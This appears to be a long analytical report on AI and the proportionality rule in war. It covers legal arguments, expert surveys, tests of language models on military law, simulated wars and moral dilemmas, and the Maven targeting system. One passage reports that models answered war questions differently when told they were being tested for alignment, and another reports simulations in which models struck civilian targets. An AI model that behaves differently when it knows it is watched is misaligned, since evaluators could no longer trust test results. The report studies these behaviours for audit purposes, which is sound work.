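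Zając divides the proportionality test into estimating the harm, assessing the advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive, and argues that different people can do these at different times. He thinks software can estimate the harm, which he calls "physics, not ethics". That gives software too much credit, because the American casualty worksheet contained many value choices. He thinks software could decide whether the harm is excessive only if it understood the social and moral world as well as a human does, so people have to decide beforehand what would be excessive.

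A military could avoid the problem by using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. Zając thinks this is true of most naval targets and almost all aerial ones. It could also send a weapon against one known target, with a limit on civilian harm chosen for that target. Zając's third proposal is a "price tag", a standing limit for each kind of military hardware in a conventional war.

A commander who orders a drone to destroy a particular radar tonight, unless more than two civilians would die, has judged the proportionality of that attack. The drone only checks whether more than two civilians would die. Armies already give pilots similar instructions, and Zając suspects that a pilot who wants to complete the mission may lower the estimate of civilian deaths to get under the limit, which a machine would have no reason to do.

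If a limit on civilian harm is set in advance for all tanks, nobody judges the attack on any particular tank. Zając replies that soldiers in a squad rarely know a target's strategic value either. They fire because the tank might kill them, or because a missile worth $80,000 is a good trade for a tank worth millions. Tanks are also more alike than the junior militants in Gaza, so a single limit would suit them better. But a tank that blocks the route of an offensive has much more military value than the same tank broken down in a field. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) states more generally that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation.

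The ICRC also says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must do everything feasible to call off an attack that has become unlawful. Zając answers that a pilot who has lost radio contact may also be acting on outdated orders. That is true, but the pilot may notice something nobody thought to mention in the orders, such as a crowd of refugees on the road.

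Whether a machine with preset limits is only carrying out a human judgment therefore depends on how much the person who set the limit knew about the attack. A limit for one radar on one night is a human judgment with a condition attached, while a limit for all tanks is a policy, like the Israeli allowances, although a conservative limit would be a much better policy. The model trained on people's scores comes closest to judging for itself, because nobody has considered the particular strike or even that kind of strike, and the software extrapolates from opinions about other strikes. An army that wants its limits to remain human judgments could make them expire after a few hours and record which officer set each one.

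### Woodcock's objections

In 2023, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock gave one of the most thorough arguments against letting machines recommend a verdict. She had worked on such a design herself. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), which she wrote with Zurek, Magdalena Pacholska and van Engers, presents a weighting model for comparing harm with advantage (Asser Institute, *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL*, 2022).

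Woodcock argues that proportionality is a standard that calls for discretion, unlike a rule such as a speed limit, and that the law protects civilians partly by requiring commanders to reason in a certain way. Evidence that a machine reaches acceptable results more often than commanders do would therefore not settle whether they may rely on it. She concludes that systems that recommend a verdict are unfit for purpose because this reasoning is qualitative, depends on context and involves the value of human life.

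She argues that a machine-learning system measures how well a case fits correlations in past data rather than considering it on its own terms. It may rely on irrelevant features and miss what matters, such as whether the people near a target are taking part in the fighting. She thinks more data would not solve this, because a commander also draws on background knowledge of the war, the army and its aims.

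Much of this describes the machine learning of 2023, particularly a classifier trained on a table of past strikes. Current language models can read the whole file on a strike, ask about missing facts and discuss a circumstance that no earlier case contained, though their verdicts may not closely match those of experts. But any system can use only the information it receives, and much of the information about a target's value is in the commander's head or in plans that nobody has entered into a computer.

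Her second premise is that harm and advantage have no common measure, while machine learning is entirely statistical. This is a good objection to a ratio such as p but a weaker one to software in general, since translation programs also run on numbers and can still choose between "thrifty" and "mean". Gunneflo and Noll doubt the premise for a different reason. They argue in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* that proportionality has itself grown from a narrow space for discretion into a master norm, built on the same cost-benefit reasoning that they criticise in AI.

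Woodcock's related point about the "reasonable military commander" standard has held up better. Officers learn what such a commander would do from shared training and experience, and their decisions give the standard its meaning. If most of those decisions started from a machine's assessment, the machine would gradually shape the standard that courts are supposed to use to judge its advice. A better machine would make this more likely, since officers would have less reason to disagree with it.

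The third premise is that people can value human life because they are mortal and can suffer. Woodcock quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who wrote in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality". She also relies on the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover.

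This premise would hold for any machine that cannot suffer or die, however capable it is. But it doesn't establish Woodcock's conclusion. It implies only that the machine can't appreciate what it is recommending, and the recommendation could still be right and useful. A commander can learn from a legal memo written by someone who doesn't care about the people it discusses. The danger is that the commander will read the machine's verdict and stop thinking, and other fields have evidence on whether people do this.

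### How information shapes the judgment

Woodcock argues separately that limiting machines to supplying facts would not remove the danger. Such systems can still distort the proportionality judgment because they are unreliable in war, reflect biases and are hard to understand.

Like the ICRC, Woodcock warns that training data rarely match the conditions of war and that enemies can deceive the software. In one experiment, researchers 3D-printed a turtle that software classified as a rifle. Woodcock also worried that armies would have to label enormous amounts of data for every situation, but this concern has dated because newer models can often learn a task from a few examples. Deception and missing information will remain problems for any system, as they are for human analysts.

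Her main example of bias is a system that reports how many civilians are in an area. Past targeting practice sometimes treated armed men of a certain age as fighters, on no other evidence. A system trained on records of that practice could leave similar men out of the civilian count, and the commander would see only the lower number. Automation bias makes this worse, and people also lose skills they no longer practise.

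Opacity is still a problem, but its form has changed. In 2023 many systems gave a score and no reasons. A language model can now supply reasons in plain English, but they may not describe what produced the output. Woodcock wants commanders to have a basic understanding of the system, an explanation of each output and a justification for how they used it, partly so that a court can examine the decision later. She does not ask for a complete technical explanation.

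Woodcock's broadest claim is that selecting information is itself a judgment about what matters. This is true of any system, and also of a staff officer who reduces a 300-page file to three pages. But the officer briefs one commander, who can ask what was left out, while a widely used program would leave out the same thing in every headquarters that used it. Woodcock still calls only for caution and scrutiny with systems that supply information, but she rejects letting a system recommend a verdict at all.

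### A different proportionality test in self-defence

Lawyers also use "proportionality" for a test that applies when a state goes to war in self-defence. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, asks whether AI could help governments apply that test. A state that suffers an armed attack may use force only if nothing short of force would protect it, and the force must be proportionate. Roscini and most scholars prefer to measure this against the purpose of stopping the attack. A state that passes this test must still apply the separate proportionality rule, which weighs civilian harm against military advantage, to every attack it makes.

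The scale of a response, its length and how far it spreads are all evidence of whether it goes beyond defence. In 2003, for example, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had acted disproportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels after a mine damaged one American warship and killed nobody.

Roscini argues that necessity and proportionality are so abstract and dependent on context that programmers would find them very hard to turn into code. Even if they succeeded, he expects the challenges to be as great as the advantages, so he recommends caution. His first argument resembles Woodcock's, but it seems weaker here. If the test is how much force is needed to stop an attack, the question is largely about means and ends, so a machine could in principle answer it without deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The question would still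 be difficult because the answer depends on what an enemy government would do next, and there are few comparable wars to learn from.

### Who answers for a wrong verdict

Most people in this debate agree that commanders stay responsible for attacks when they delegate part of the assessment to software. Zurek and colleagues say that delegation moves the human decision earlier, to a point when the commander has to know how reliable the system is, predict roughly how it will behave and limit where it operates. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues instead that the commander has no responsibility for the proportionality assessment when the system is truly autonomous, and that this does not necessarily make the system illegal. If that is right, it is a strong reason not to use such a system.

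A system's advice leaves the commander's formal duty unchanged but could affect a trial. Suppose the screen reads "proportionate", the commander strikes and the harm is plainly excessive. Under the reasonable-commander standard, the commander is judged on the information available at the time, which would include a verdict from a system the army had tested and told its officers to trust. The defence would certainly mention it. If the screen had read "excessive" and the commander had struck anyway, the log would help the prosecution. An army therefore has a motive to make the system permissive, so that its verdicts protect officers at trial rather than incriminate them.

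The person who chose p, the people who scored the examples and the developers all contributed to the verdict, but none of them ordered the strike. It would be very difficult to prove that any of them had the state of mind required for a war crime. Woodcock adds that armies may dismiss harm that results from the software's known limits as a series of accidents, even if the same error recurs. The state remains liable, because Article 91 of the Protocol makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do, but victims can rarely enforce that liability.

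Arkin's design included a "responsibility advisor", which would make a named operator accept responsibility before a mission and again before overriding the governor. The operator's acceptance means little if they can't check what the software does. Acceptance by whoever set the limit would mean more, because that person at least had time to think about it.

International rules might eventually require something similar. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. They still disagree about whether the rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have opposed binding rules.

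The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and that lets the rest target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In 2023, seven countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed looser draft articles. Under these articles, users would have to consider, among other things, whether civilians would be present and how well the weapon performs in order to comply with the proportionality rule.

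Software that only displays a verdict may fall outside the new rules. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, and deals with decision-support systems separately. But research cited by Roscini found that the difference between the two can depend on how an army configures and commands a system rather than on the system itself. The same proportionality module could advise an officer in one unit and launch a missile in another.

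## Tests of experts and language models on acceptable civilian harm

To test whether a program judges proportionality well, an army needs good verdicts to compare with the program's. It could show a few hundred lawyers and officers the same strikes and ask how many civilian deaths would be too many, but when researchers tried something similar, the experts disagreed. Others have since tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on military law, simulated wars and moral dilemmas. These tests show much more about how consistent the models' answers are than about whether they are right.

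### How far experts agree

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, asked experts, officers and ordinary people to apply the proportionality rule by judging how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. *Study Reveals*, an article from the Israel Democracy Institute, the think tank where Sulitzeanu-Kenan is a researcher, reports that the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens.

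The researchers judged the answers by convergence (whether experts who see the same case reach similar conclusions), sensitivity (whether answers change with the facts that matter) and robustness (whether answers resist bias). The academics and officers did well on sensitivity and understood the proportionality rule in the abstract, unlike the ordinary citizens. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Statman and colleagues concluded that the rule may not reliably protect civilians even when armies try to obey it.

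Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that what was missing was a coefficient, a number to multiply by a target's military value to get the permitted number of civilian deaths. He had hoped that experts would help to find it, "but they couldn't". This coefficient is the limit p that Zurek and colleagues left blank in their software design.

Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, and the Israel Democracy Institute reports a divide between Americans and others among the academics too. The Israeli officers' answers are hard to reconcile with the high allowances for civilian deaths that Israeli intelligence officers later described in Gaza. Both accounts could be true, because officers give their personal opinions in a questionnaire but may have to apply a number that someone else chose in a war. A model trained on the questionnaires would learn the opinions officers state,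 which may be stricter or laxer than what their army does.

The officers' disagreement also weakens Woodcock's claim that shared training and experience teach officers what a reasonable military commander would do. The surveyed officers presumably had such training and still did not give similar answers. However, a commander in a headquarters can consult a lawyer and argue with colleagues, so commanders' decisions probably differ less than the survey answers did.

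An earlier experiment suggests where some of the disagreement comes from. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports how 331 Israeli lawyers and law graduates judged a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. In mid-2013, each read one of 16 versions of the plan, which combined four goals with four levels of risk to people's rights. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could measure how much each change in the facts altered the chance that a lawyer would call the plan proportionate.

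| Change in the plan | Effect on the chance of approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The goal is to prevent an attack, not to punish one | +20.0 |
| The attack to be prevented would be severe | −1.2 (could be chance) |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 (could be chance) |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 (borderline) |
| The targets' car is outside the city | +23.7 |
| The targets are on a motorcycle, so passengers are less likely | +1.9 (could be chance) |

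The lawyers' answers changed with the facts, mostly in the direction the law would suggest. But they seem to have paid little attention to how much the killing would achieve. They cared whether the operation would prevent an attack, but much less about how bad that attack would be or how important the targets were. The researchers warn that clumsy wording or the size of the sample might explain this. If the effect is real, the lawyers' judgments shared a weakness with the American casualty worksheet and the Israeli allowances, which both leave out most of what a particular strike would gain.

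Approval varied more with the lawyers' political views than with any single fact. Leaving aside the few people at either extreme, the chance of approval was 90.9% among lawyers who called themselves hawks on the Arab-Israeli conflict, 78.1% in the centre and 52.1% among doves. Nobody can assign political views at random, so something else about hawks and doves might account for part of the gap. Changing the facts shifted approval by similar amounts in both groups, so they apparently agreed about which facts mattered but disagreed about how much harm was acceptable.

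The researchers had expected a more structured test to reduce the influence of politics. They asked the lawyers for an overall judgment and also asked separately whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would work, whether a less harmful plan would do, and whether the gain justified the harm. Requiring a yes to all four made approval less likely but did not narrow the political gap. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get agreement by giving commanders a checklist or having a model work through the rule step by step. However, this is a single study of a bitterly contested policy in one country, and the researchers suspect that facts would matter more in real decisions, and politics less.

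### Grading a model without an answer key

Developers usually train and grade a model on separate sets of cases with known answers, but they can only compare a verdict on proportionality with other people's opinions. There may still be a right answer even though the experts disagree, since some of them may be mistaken, but developers have no obvious way to tell which ones.

A language model could give whichever verdict most experts favor. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts call a strike excessive. Two experts picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that gives the majority's verdict agrees with a randomly picked expert 60% of the time. Its developer could truthfully advertise that the model agrees with experts more often than experts agree with each other. The claim would be true for almost any split, even if the majority was wrong.

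The choice of panel members would matter too. Israeli doves were almost evenly divided on the plans they read, so most of them probably said no to the versions with more risk to bystanders, while most hawks would still have said yes. A developer could get either label by recruiting different lawyers. Asking experts for the most deaths they would accept doesn't help much. If five experts answered 0, 2, 5, 10 and 40, the median would be 5 and the mean 11.4, so a developer who used the mean would let one permissive expert more than double the limit.

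Yet this disagreement is probably the best argument for letting a machine judge. If experts who all understand the rule set very different limits, whether a family survives may depend on which officer is on duty. In *Human Realignment*, a study of language models as aids to legal decisions, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) note that people can program machines to decide comparable cases alike. That consistency would have some value even if nobody knew the right limit, for the same reason that we object when two judges give very different sentences for the same crime.

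The value of consistency depends on the limit being applied, as an invented example shows. Ten headquarters each consider ten strikes on similar targets, and each strike would kill six civilians. Five of the commanders accept no more than two deaths per strike and the other five accept up to ten, so half of the strikes go ahead and 300 civilians die. If a perfectly consistent program replaced the commanders' judgment, a limit of five deaths would stop every strike, while a limit of seven would allow all 100 and 600 civilians would die.

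A program's single limit is easier to inspect and correct than ten officers' habits. But a permissive program affects every headquarters, while a permissive officer affects only one. The reported Israeli allowances were also consistent, but that didn't show they were lawful. The argument for consistency therefore works best when an accountable person has chosen the limit and the machine only applies it. In that case, the machine isn't making the judgment that the experts disagreed about.

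Testers can still test a model's sensitivity and robustness without knowing the right verdicts. A model that calls a strike excessive at three deaths should also call it excessive at six if nothing else changes. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* held the lawyers to a similar standard, under which approval should never become less likely when the goal gets worthier or the harm smaller. A model should also give the same verdict when a file describes the same facts in other words. A model that always answered "excessive" would pass both tests, so testers would need to add some easy cases, including a few in which the harm is plainly acceptable. These tests could disqualify a bad model, but testers could not use them to choose between two models that pass them all if one draws the line at three deaths and the other at twelve.

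An AI system's forecast of how many experts would call a strike excessive is easier to check than its own judgment of whether the strike is excessive, because testers can ask the experts. The forecast would also show a commander when experts were likely to disagree, though someone would still have to decide which experts' opinions count.

A sequel to the survey, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), goes further and argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give commanders practical guidance. It suggests viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. This approach would put more weight on whether the commander acted as a conscientious and humane officer would than on whether the deaths exceeded some number. Amichai Cohen, a law professor who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's national security programme,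 proposed focusing instead on what an army did before deciding to attack and how it investigated the harm to civilians afterwards.

Both proposals make a machine's verdict less useful. Reading "proportionate" off a screen doesn't show that an officer has good character or that anyone looked for a safer plan. A machine would help more by searching for other ways to attack or recording who checked what. But neither proposal limits how many civilian deaths an officer may accept. One conscientious officer with excellent records might accept forty where another would refuse two.

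### Knowing the rule

The simplest thing to test is whether a model knows the rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. Models from three families wrote the questions from passages in these texts, and people checked that the text supported the answer marked as correct.

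The best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, scored 95.4%, and the worst, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1%. Random guessing among the three options would score about 33%. Refusals were rare, and the model that refused most often, Qwen 3 Next 80B, declined nine questions.

One sample question concerns an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. Test-takers must identify the main legal constraint on the attack, not judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. The correct option restates the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions. The other options are that any civilian death makes an attack unlawful and that civilians killed incidentally have no legal protection. The correct answer would be the same if the attack were going to kill 1,500 people, so a model could get full marks without weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

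A sample question filed under "Proportionality and Necessity" is even less relevant, because it covers a different rule with the same name that doesn't involve civilians. The question concerns how much force a unit may use to defend itself, and the correct answer is that the force may be more intense than the enemy's but may not exceed what the situation requires.

Johns and colleagues found that the models were better at identifying facts and stated constraints than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. They regard a high score as evidence that a model is competent on structured questions, not that it is ready to act autonomously. They suggest using the benchmark to screen models before the military buys them, which seems sensible, since a model that doesn't know the rule is unlikely to apply it well. But the academics and officers in Statman's study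 also understood the rule and still disagreed about cases. Most of the models tested were small or already old in 2026, and newer ones have replaced the top scorers.

### Choosing targets in a simulated war

Drinkall (2025) studied how models choose targets themselves in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. He ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, whose developers all had contracts with the Pentagon. Newer models have since replaced all three. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn. The 30 available actions included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike.

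Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on plainly civilian ones. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike a casualty figure, the average from three real incidents of that kind. The figures ranged from 5 deaths for a bridge and 6 for a telecom relay to 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential city. He named the measure after the American casualty cut-off value, but it describes the strikes a model chose and does not limit them.

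| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The average casualty figure per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Moving the war between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made much less difference than changing the model. The average across all three models rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. With only 30 runs per model, not every gap between them is statistically significant, but the models clearly did not all behave alike. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is in effect choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

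That conclusion seems right, and it also applies to consistency. If an army replaced its officers' varied judgments with one model's, its limits on civilian harm would depend on which model won the contract, and they might change with the next software update. Another worry is that a model that looks restrained when asked a single question may become less so over a long exchange.

These simulations provide less evidence about proportionality. Bombing a hospital that has no military use is unlawful before anyone weighs harm against advantage. The simulations assigned no casualty figure to strikes on military targets, so bombing a command bunker in a crowded street would have counted as harmless. Average deaths per strike can also mislead. A model that strikes nine bridges and one residential city averages 26.6, while one that strikes ten railway stations averages 30, although only the first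 has deliberately bombed a city full of civilians. Drinkall's separate count of civilian targets is useful because it shows this difference.

He also acknowledges that offering 15 strikes among 30 actions may have encouraged the models to attack. He claims only that the models differed when they faced the same crisis, not that each crisis had one correct decision.

### Telling a model which values to apply

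If models come with different limits, an army could try telling a model in writing which values to apply. Engel and colleagues tested whether this works, using 41 moral dilemmas like the one in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They collected 65,575 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, OpenAI models that newer ones have replaced. They compared these with people's answers to the same dilemmas, taken from earlier studies and a popular website.

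Without special instructions, the models chose to sacrifice the smaller group 64% of the time on average, compared with 52% for people. They were therefore more utilitarian, meaning they put more weight on the number of lives saved. GPT-4 and o3-mini accounted for most of the gap. The models also disagreed with people about which dilemmas justified a sacrifice.

The researchers then gave the model an additional instruction. One version was deontological, ruling out certain acts whatever they achieve, and it forbade weighing one life against another. Another was to save as many lives as possible, and a third was to balance human dignity against the number of lives.

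| Instruction | GPT-4 chose the sacrifice | o3-mini chose the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Never weigh lives against each other | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity against numbers | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 largely ignored the ban on weighing lives, while o3-mini mostly obeyed it. GPT-3.5 declined to choose in 69% of its answers under the ban and in 80% under the instruction to balance. Engel and colleagues point out that a court could not have learned any of this from the models' public documentation. They were fairly hopeful about later models because o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, had obeyed the ban much better than GPT-4.

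The instruction to balance is closest to what the proportionality rule requires, but o3-mini's answers hardly changed when it received that instruction. The researchers interpret this as a failure to follow the instruction. They may be right, but a mildly utilitarian model would already treat dignity as less than absolute and count the number of lives saved, as the instruction requires. Showing that o3-mini balanced badly would require knowing how often a model that balanced well would choose the sacrifice, and nobody has established that.

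An army would face the same difficulty. It could easily check whether a model obeys the instruction "never approve a strike expected to kill more than two civilians", but if it told the model to "give great weight to civilian life", it could not tell from the answers whether the model gave enough. The instructions an army can verify are mostly those in which people have already weighed civilian harm against military advantage.

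A utilitarian model would not necessarily be harsher on civilians than a human commander. It would reject a strike that kills five people for a trivial gain. But it might approve the strike on the radio relay if someone told it that the guided rockets would kill more than 1.5 people on average, and a commander who wants the strike has an incentive to say so.

### The same facts in different words

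A machine's verdicts are consistent only if they don't depend on how the officer phrases the question. Several studies from 2026 tested whether phrasing changes newer models' answers, but in civilian decisions and decisions about war as a whole. None covered judgments of whether the harm from a particular strike was excessive.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medicine, money, careers and consumer rights in which somebody has to decide whether to take a risk, such as a treatment that may fail. They stated the odds either as a gain ("60% chance of success") or as the equivalent loss ("40% chance of not succeeding") and asked seven models to recommend yes, no or uncertain. Switching the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

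Answers switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and about nine in ten of these made the advice more cautious when the wording stressed the loss. The effect is milder than the headline figure suggests, but it could still matter to a commander. "A 30% chance that the family is inside" and "a 70% chance that the house is empty" are the same forecast. If the effect carries over to strikes, a model would tend to be more permissive when given the second version. People are prone to this bias too, so the model might reinforce the officer's mistake instead of correcting it.

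Zhang and colleagues also found that converting the probabilities to a standard form before the model answered reduced the share of recommendations that changed from 34.2% to 6.7% in one comparison. A military system could do the same by always giving both the chance that the house is occupied and the chance that it is empty. This would be worth doing even if the system only supplied facts, because it would also help human readers.

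How much wording affects a model's answers varies with the model and the question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), adding one set of phrases, some about an existential threat, raised the rate at which a DeepSeek model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons from 15.8% to 24.0%. The same phrases had no clear effect on a Claude model, whose rate went from 9.6% to 10.7%. DeepSeek's change may not have been a mistake, because a threat to a country's existence might be a reason to act differently.

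*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes a case where rewording an option had little effect on models' choices. Models had to allocate treatment between two patients who differed only in past behaviour that had harmed one patient's health, and they mostly chose to decide at random. They kept doing so when the researchers relabelled the option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". Even when the label was "decline to choose", they picked it more than half the time. But the patients had equal medical prospects, which gave the models an easy way to avoid judging that a commander doesn't have when deciding whether five deaths are too many for a radio relay.

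In *The Prompt War* (2025), the political scientist Maxim Chupilkin tested which facts most affect a language model's decisions about war. GPT-4o-mini rated its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. High public support at home raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23, while high civilian deaths lowered it by only 6. The design may explain part of that gap, since "high" civilian deaths meant 10,000 or more and "low" still meant up to 5,000.

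Chupilkin's follow-up, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), used 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. He described a proposed war using five factors, each either low or high: chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. He ran all 32 combinations ten times with each model. He then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

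That sentence lowered the average willingness to go to war from 20.7 to 7.3. The score fell for every model, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 once it was added. This happened mainly because success and public support counted for less. On average, the models did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths.

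The war's stated purpose was to force another government to change its policy. International law forbids starting a war for that reason, so one could argue that the right score was zero in all 32 cases and that the extra sentence improved the answers. But that sentence was about being tested and added no facts about the war, and a commander relying on the model would not type it.

A test is less informative if the model can recognise it as a test. An army might give a model a hundred practice strikes, approve of the weight it puts on civilian lives, and then find that it applies different weights in service. Chupilkin recommends that auditors compare tests that announce their purpose with tests that don't, and vary the facts systematically to see what drives the answers. An army could also slip invented strikes into the model's ordinary work, provided that nobody could mistake them for real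 ones.

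## The Maven system in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used a language model to help choose targets when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its commanders planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that at the time ran Anthropic's model Claude alongside older kinds of AI. The Pentagon says people made every decision to strike. But Maven reportedly produces much more than facts. According to one newspaper, its outputs include an evaluation of whether a strike is legal.

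### What Maven shows its users

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video, because the military had far more footage than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from it in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The current system puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 people used it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

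The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) adds details of the system's wartime use, partly from public remarks by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

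The claim about legality comes from a March 2026 Guardian article, which the website Madan reposted (*AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*). The article names no source for the claim. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) repeats the claim but adds the word "reportedly".

| Output | What users reportedly get | How firm the report is | Fact or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
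| Detections | Yellow boxes around possible targets in live video | Firm: Pentagon demonstrations | Factual input, after a threshold |
| Target lists | Sites sorted by type, such as radar stations | Fairly firm: officials say Maven identified targets | Recommendation of what to consider attacking |
| Priority rankings | Targets in order of strategic importance | Fairly firm: officials say it picked out top priorities | Judgment of military advantage |
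| Weapon choices | A ranking of the units that could strike, and suggested munitions | Firm: Stanley's remarks and CSIS | Depends on the ranking criteria |
| Courses of action | A plan with a unit, a direction of attack and munitions | Firm: Stanley's remarks | Recommendation |
| Damage assessments | A review of damage reports, then a new target list | Weaker: Klare names no source | Factual input, then recommendation |
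| Legal evaluation | An assessment of the "legal grounds for a strike" | Weak: one unsourced sentence | Possibly a verdict |

The yellow box Maven draws around a lorry is close to a purely factual input, but it can be wrong. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Newer versions are presumably better. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran.

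The priority ranking involves more judgment than it appears to. Strategic importance is much of what lawyers mean by military advantage, so the ranking supplies one side of the proportionality judgment. In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage well. A commander will probably accept more civilian deaths to destroy a bunker that Maven ranks third out of 1,000 than one it ranks 900th. But a rank doesn't measure how much advantage a strike would bring, so even the third-ranked target may offer very little if the whole list is poor.

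In the Pentagon's demonstrations, users compare the time, distance and fuel for each unit that could carry out a strike. The comparison is factual but leaves out civilian harm. CSIS says the same interface includes information about civilian populations. Neither CSIS nor Klare mentions a forecast of civilian deaths, so the collateral damage estimate may come from a separate program or from a feature that the public hasn't seen.

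An evaluation of "legal grounds" could mean checking whether a building is on the list of protected sites, which is a factual lookup, or whether the right officer has approved a strike, which is an administrative check. Software would be judging proportionality only if it decided whether the expected deaths were excessive, and none of these reports says that Maven does this. CSIS does describe one legal tool that uses a language model, but it is a policy library that helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

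It is also unclear how much the language models contributed, so it would be a mistake to attribute every target to Claude, or to any chatbot. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that commentators mistook Claude for the main driver of American targeting, and that Maven is not best understood as an "AI targeting system". Just Security reports that in June the Pentagon's AI chief stated under oath that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

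### Minutes per target

CSIS says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could spend longer on each because many people can work on different targets at once. The time available per target depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon has not disclosed. The only public hint is an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the American invasion of Iraq.

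The figures below assume that everyone works a 12-hour shift and does nothing but review targets. They add together the minutes that different people spend on the same target.

| People reviewing targets | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 100 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 3 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 60 hours |

With 20 people, the 14 minutes would have to cover everything, including confirming what the building is, looking for civilians, choosing a weapon and judging proportionality. If five of them had to look at each target, each person would have less than three minutes per target.

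The United States probably had more than 20 people doing this work. The first day may also be a poor guide to later ones, because planners can prepare opening strikes months ahead. They have less time later in the campaign, since the system can reportedly read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, answered such worries in March by saying that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*). That may well be true, but a commander can make the final decision without judging proportionality, for example by clicking on the top option without asking how many people live next door. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

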